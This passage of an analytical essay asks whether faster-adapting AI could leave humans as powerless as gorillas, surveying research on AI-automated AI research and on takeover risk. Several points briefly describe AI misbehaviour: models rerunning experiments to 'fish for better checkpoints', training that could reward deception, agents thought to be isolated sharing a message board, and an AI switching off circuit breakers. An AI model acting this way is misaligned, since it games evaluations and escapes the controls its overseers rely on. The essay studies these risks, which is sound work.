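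In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, GPT-6 Astra adapted by working out the rules of each game while it played. By contrast, OpenAI's staff, with help from their AI tools, produced the rise in score from 0.43% to 62.7% between two OpenAI models.

It matters who makes the changes, although an opponent of the football club might not care, since the team is better either way. If a 3.6-month doubling time depends on engineers, data centres and a company's decision to start another training run, then the company and its models together adapt at that speed. The models alone can adapt only through the faster channels, within the limits of fixed weights. That would change if AI systems took over improving AI.

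### AI doing AI research

AI systems have taken over part of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

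A follow-up report from OpenAI in November found that the agents' abilities were uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software for running models.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment on how much difference a newer model makes to a person's work. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast.

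METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data and interviews to estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concludes that AI doing AI research probably explains most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence could be read in several ways.

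By Amdahl's law, even if AI made some steps of the research instantaneous, the whole process would become twice as fast only if those steps had previously taken half of the total time. Their share could be smaller if, as METR thinks, AI is responsible for most but not all of the acceleration.

AI still does poorly at carrying out a whole research project alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gains, adjusted for how slowly its own method ran, apparently by copying older techniques, while Fable 5 achieved none. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5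 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model.

Newer models that had probably seen the published method in training did better but still didn't match its results. So carrying out a research idea was hard for them even when they didn't have to come up with it. These results are compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can speed up research that people direct even if it can't direct research itself.

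It is uncertain whether the process will reinforce itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. Better models do more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second stage could be the weak one, because AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the available chips can run only ten large experiments at once, a thousand researchers can't each run one. Davidson thinks a doubling of speed rules out the most pessimistic views about this limit, but the limit could still take effect later.

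### Human and AI cycle times

The table compares the AI channels with their nearest human equivalents. The times in each row usually come from different tasks, so only large differences mean much. "Measured" includes historical records and companies' own figures, and a time measured in one case may not be typical.

| Channel | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Working out a new task | About 10 minutes per ARC-AGI-3 game (measured) | About 40 minutes per computer task for GPT-6 Astra (measured) |
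| Keeping a lesson for later | Minutes for a written note, weeks or more for a practised skill (guess) | Seconds to minutes for a note (guess) |
| Passing it to others | Two winters for Amundsen's crew to learn Arctic skills (measured) | Seconds to copy a file to other instances (guess) |
| Retraining | Years for a new profession (guess) | Up to 2 hours for Cursor's autocomplete model (measured); weeks for a leading general model (guess) |
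| Changing shared rules | 43 days to patch a known flaw, 32 months to agree on the EU's AI Act (measured) | Depends on the people who run the systems |
| New generation | 19 to 29 years (measured) | 2 to 3 months between releases (measured) |
| Research that speeds up later research | Decades (guess) | Months, with people still directing the work (guess) |

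## Whether faster AI would put humans in the gorillas' position

AI systems can share a lesson in seconds, and their developers release new versions every few months, while people often need years to change a law. That gap alone does not give AI control over people. The argument that humans could end up like gorillas has the further premise that AI will keep getting faster and that people and their institutions will not speed up to match.

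### The case for a dangerous gap

Computer chips operate at least a million times as fast as neurons. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) points out that an AI that thought a million times as fast as a person would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a negotiation. AI generations could also be much shorter. A capable human adult takes nine months of pregnancy and about 20 years to raise, whereas an AI system could copy itself exactly or edit its own code. Hendrycks thinks that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than the time they take, and that millions of AI generations could fit into one human lifetime.

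Natural selection works on anything that varies, resembles its predecessors, and spreads faster or slower depending on its traits. AI systems qualify, because companies build new models from old ones and copy the most successful. Hendrycks expects competition to gradually remove people from decisions. At first, a company might check every advert an AI system writes for it. After a year without serious mistakes, it might stop checking, and later let the system plan whole campaigns and use a bank account. Companies that keep the slower human checks lose business to those that don't. If people still had to approve each decision, the argument would be much weaker, because AI could act only as fast as they approved.

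Hendrycks probably puts too much weight on the number of generations. When bacteria evolved resistance as they spread across a dish of antibiotics, the lineages that mutated fastest got across no sooner than the rest. An AI that rewrote its code a thousand times an hour would improve only if it could tell which changes helped, and evidence for many tasks takes months to arrive. People also choose which AI systems to keep, much as breeders choose dogs, so they can select for obedience as well as usefulness. Hendrycks answers that people can select only for what they can observe, which also favours systems that merely appear useful.

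In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch starts from the claim that transistors can switch about ten million times as fast as brain cells fire. To an AI that ran at that speed, one year would be like ten million years, and people would seem about as active as plants. Critch conveys this by showing people a slow-motion video in which the crowd beside a stopping train looks almost frozen. One commenter on the post prefers this comparison to the gorilla analogy because it assumes less about how an AI would think.

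But an AI model doesn't think as fast as its chip runs, because it needs a vast number of operations to produce one sentence. If GPT-6 Astra worked ten million times as fast as a person, the 40 minutes it spends on a typical computer task would equal about 760 years of human work. Another commenter finds a hundredfold speedup much more plausible and thinks the argument mostly holds at that speed.

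### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more concerned with how faster technological change would affect human decisions. They imagine the changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The United States would drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the project to build one. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

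The danger comes from speeding up technology but not people. If people sped up as well, history would simply run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare speeding up technology alone to a world in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They think such a decade is likely once AI can do as much research as all human researchers together. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimated in early 2025 that the number of AI systems companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because computing power for running models grew 2.5-fold and efficiency tenfold. Progress would speed up by less than this, because discoveries get harder to find and additional researchers often duplicate each other's work. Allowing for this, they calculate that research effort would have to grow about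 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. In their conservative scenario, it grows ten million-fold.

The need for experiments and equipment could still slow research. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine did not advance at all. They also expect AI to design better experiments and get more from existing data. Even after raising the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

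The reply about averages supports their forecast, but uneven progress would make it harder for people to respond to the changes. Faster mathematics can't replace a drug trial. If AI made it much easier to design a dangerous virus but hardly sped up vaccine testing, average progress would be high and people would still fall further behind the threat.

### Can the human leap happen again?

The writer Magnus Vinding thinks the comparison with apes is misleading because people differ from apes in ways that AI can't differ from people. His *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) describes how humans gained two abilities they had entirely lacked: symbolic language, which lets them develop sciences, and the ability to improve the technology they inherit. An AI could have better physics than people, but it could not repeat the step from no physics to some physics.

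People can understand a more capable mind in a way that apes can't understand people. Vinding quotes Robin Hanson's point that goldfish fail to understand humans because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans can use economics, game theory and physics to reason about very powerful machines, and can even calculate how much computing a machine built around a star could do.

Vinding is probably right that no later step will be quite like those two, but a difference of degree can still decide a contest, as one of Vinding's own examples shows. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results, Magnus Carlsen's peak is about 2,500 points above a beginner, and one estimate puts the best possible machine only about 700 points above Carlsen. Vinding takes this as a sign that the range of human ability is surprisingly wide. Yet a player rated 700 points lower can expect to score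 only about 1.5% against the stronger player. Carlsen understands chess extremely well, including the machine's goal, and would still lose nearly every game.

If Vinding is right, speed could matter more between people and AI than it did between people and gorillas. Gorillas could not have found a useful response to rifles, however much time they had. People could learn to make or use many of the things an AI invented, so their main problem might be too little time to do so.

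The AI researcher Quintin Pope gives another reason to doubt that the human leap will happen again. Some writers on AI risk expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI abilities like the one that separated humans from other animals. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes the human jump to a bottleneck specific to evolution. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes are passed on. Pope estimates that a human brain updates about 1.2 billion times in 20 years, while evolution updates the genes once. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. In Pope's account, the jump was so large because so much learning had previously been lost. AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result, so Pope sees no similar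 loss for AI to eliminate.

Pope gets the figure of 100,000 by counting updates to brains and genes. These updates need not make a population any better at surviving, so the figure is not a measured difference in adaptation speed. In Perreault's data, artefacts changed only about six times as fast as animal bodies over a thousand years. Many of those animals bred much faster than humans do, but that can't explain the gap between six and 100,000.

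AI may also lose more of what it learns than Pope allows, because the leading models' weights stay fixed in ordinary use. It's hard to tell how much continual learning would add, since developers already use some of that experience in further training.

Pope accepts that AI could still improve very fast in other ways, such as by speeding up AI research. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this has begun. Pope expects such improvement to be less abrupt than the rise of humans, and thinks researchers can study its risks by experimenting on current systems.

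### Shared knowledge and AI tools

Much of a person's power comes from other people. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America. Alice may spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can buy drinks from across the ocean because he inherited knowledge, tools and ways of cooperating. Grace concludes that a machine only as intelligent as one person would gain very little from its intelligence alone. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

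Carlsmith raises similar doubts about whether intelligence explains human dominance. A single human without education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Chimpanzees are also much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. The mouse example also counts against a simple speed explanation, because mice have much shorter generations than chimpanzees but don't control what happens to chimpanzees.

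But AI can also use humanity's shared knowledge. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers can run many copies that work together. Grace's own best guess is that AI systems will easily outdo people at extracting information from this shared knowledge and at coordinating. Some knowledge would be harder for them to get, such as the habits people learn by working together or the know-how built into a factory.

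Grace's point about what society allows AI systems to do is stronger. Bob can use modern technology because he can earn money, own things and make contracts. If an AI system's owners collect all the income from its work, the system may gain little power, however useful it is. People don't have to think quickly for this limit to hold, but they do have to keep the rules in place, and AI systems must be unable to get around them.

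People will also have AI tools. Grace argues that "human level" is a moving target for this reason. An AI system that made art on its own in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than a person using that year's image generators. Grace makes an exception for rapidly changing strategic situations, where the delay in using a tool could matter.

However, humans do not act as a single group, and some will have better tools than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a takeover by the people who control the most advanced AI as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. If a few people took control in this way, most others might have as little say over their future as gorillas have over theirs.

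### How much faster thinking helps

Suppose that responding to a new problem takes people 30 days of thought and 30 days of physical work, such as building and testing equipment. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast finishes the thinking in 0.3 days, but the physical work still takes 30 days. It therefore responds in 30.3 days, only about twice as fast as people, who need 60. However fast the AI thinks, its response takes at least 30 days.

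If the contest is entirely digital, like finding and fixing flaws in software, and a response takes people 60 days of thought, the same AI would finish in 0.6 days, a hundred times as fast.

People could also use an equally fast AI themselves. They might, for example, let it do the thinking but spend three days checking its plan before they act.

| Who responds | Half thought, half physical work | All thought |
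|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 60 days | 60 days |
| People with AI, including three days of checking | 33.3 days | 3.6 days |
| AI acting alone | 30.3 days | 0.6 days |

When half of the work is physical, checking makes people with AI only about 10% slower than AI acting alone. In the digital contest they are six times slower, and checking takes up more than four-fifths of their time. They could catch up by skipping the check, but then the AI would be making the decision. Hendrycks describes this kind of pressure, and the calculation suggests it will be strongest where there is little physical work.

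Better planning could reduce the amount of physical work. If it halved the work, an AI acting alone would need 15.3 days, about a quarter of the original 60, but people with AI could benefit from the same plan. Commenters on Critch's post add that a fast AI could talk to thousands of people at once and hire some of them to do things for it. That would get around its lack of a body, but the people it hired would still work at human speed. Machines could move faster, but one commenter notes that the energy needed rises with the square of the speed, so moving a drone 100 times as fast would take at least 10,000 times as much energy.

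### Whether deployment sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that most important tasks involve long delays of this kind. A new AI method, they say, has little effect until companies build useful products from it and people change how they work. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because developers could expand road testing only as far as safety allowed. Electricity took about 40 years to raise productivity noticeably because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

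Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if research on AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that the long path from a new ability to its effects gives people many chances to step in. They accept that humans are slow but consider this irrelevant in most areas. Where a job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole system.

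The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagrees in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on the most cautious ones. Hospitals may be slow to buy AI systems for predicting sepsis, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals. It also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. Some teenagers can drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so the cars may have progressed slowly because AI needed so much data at the time, and that need could fall.

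The AI Futures Project is most concerned about AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works, so slow adoption elsewhere doesn't delay it much. This is a good answer to the claim that deployment is always slow. The figures on doctors are less relevant to control, since a doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion still decides what to do.

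Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also weaker for conflict than for ordinary business. They leave military AI out of their original essay because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they write that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisational adoption. But defenders often do, for example when they have to test and install patches, and in those cases slow deployment helps the attacker.

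### What people can do before a threat arrives

Gorillas couldn't have known that people would one day come with rifles and build roads through their forests, but people have been warning one another about highly intelligent machines since long before such machines were possible. People also build the machines, and Carlsmith considers this a more important difference than any doubt about intelligence. Whether human control over the process will be good enough is, Carlsmith adds, another question.

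Preparation can make up for a large difference in speed. In the example with 30 days of physical work, people who expect the problem could do 25 days of that work beforehand. They would then need 8.3 days to respond: five for the remaining physical work, three for checking, and 0.3 for thinking done by AI. An AI that starts from nothing would need 30.3 days. Preparation also made Moderna's vaccine quick to design.

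Some preparation can help even if people don't know exactly what is coming. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend paying people to report software flaws, using AI to test the security of hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic biology materials. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, so that no single group can easily take control of the most advanced AI. They also want governments to remove rules that needlessly stop officials from using advanced AI, since officials will need it when they have to make decisions quickly.

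People can also impose rules that slow the faster side down, which gorillas cannot do to hunters. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically after a sharp fall. Because these rules are set in advance, nobody has to react as fast as the trading programs.

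A circuit breaker works because trading programs have to use an exchange that people control. It would be much less useful against an AI system that could switch it off or move its activity elsewhere.

### When foresight fails

People can't prepare for a plan they don't know about, as Ukraine's surprise drone attack on Russian air bases showed. A fast AI could likewise appear harmless until it was too late to respond. Hendrycks argues that training might encourage deception because people reward answers they believe are true, and those beliefs will sometimes be wrong when the AI knows more than they do. Carlsmith contrasts a machine that seeks power with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid the clean-up.

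This doesn't show that AI systems are hiding such plans. But developers can already be mistaken about what their systems are doing, as when the supposedly isolated agents shared a message board.

Disagreement can be as damaging as secrecy, because people who see a danger years in advance may not persuade enough others to act. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to become more resilient and consider drastic restrictions on AI companies harmful, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself so quickly that ordinary measures won't be enough. Even agreement may not lead to action. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in May 2026 that both camps supported transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but that the US government had taken no concrete steps. They blame this partly on how many people and agencies can block a decision.

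Dependence on AI creates a different problem, because the system that helps people respond may be the one they need to respond to. In the digital example, people with AI needed 3.6 days, assuming three days is long enough to find any faults in the AI's plan. If they no longer trusted the AI and had to do all the thinking themselves, they would need 60 days again. A second AI could check the first, but this would help only if it didn't have the same faults.

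Hendrycks adds that people are less likely to switch off a system once it has become part of their daily operations. Suppose a hospital uses AI to schedule operations, order medicines and plan staffing. It could turn the system off, but patients might suffer while staff did the work by hand. After some years, few staff might remember how. A society could lose skills because people stopped practising them, even without a disaster like the epidemic that left the Polar Inuit unable to build kayaks.

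### When humans would be like the gorillas

The gorilla analogy would be a good guide to the human position if four conditions held together:

- AI systems change people's situation faster than people can respond. A high rate of improvement is not enough by itself.
- The systems can act on a large scale without waiting for human approval. They may be able to do so because the contest is digital, or because they control robots or have enough people willing to work for them.
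- People can't make up the difference with AI tools that they understand and trust.
- People have not prepared well enough, or the limits they set in advance no longer work.

An AI would not have to be hostile to humans to put them in the gorillas' position. Rangers and vets treat mountain gorillas well, but the gorillas still depend on people, and humans could depend on a well-meaning AI in the same way. The AI's goals would determine how well people lived, but people would have lost control of their future whatever those goals were.

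These conditions could hold in some areas long before others. Software security is closest to the digital example, and attackers are often already ahead of the patches. AI systems would find it harder to do without people in mining, farming or building power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots will eventually be able to build more robots and run factories with almost no human labour. They think this change would start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first of these robots.
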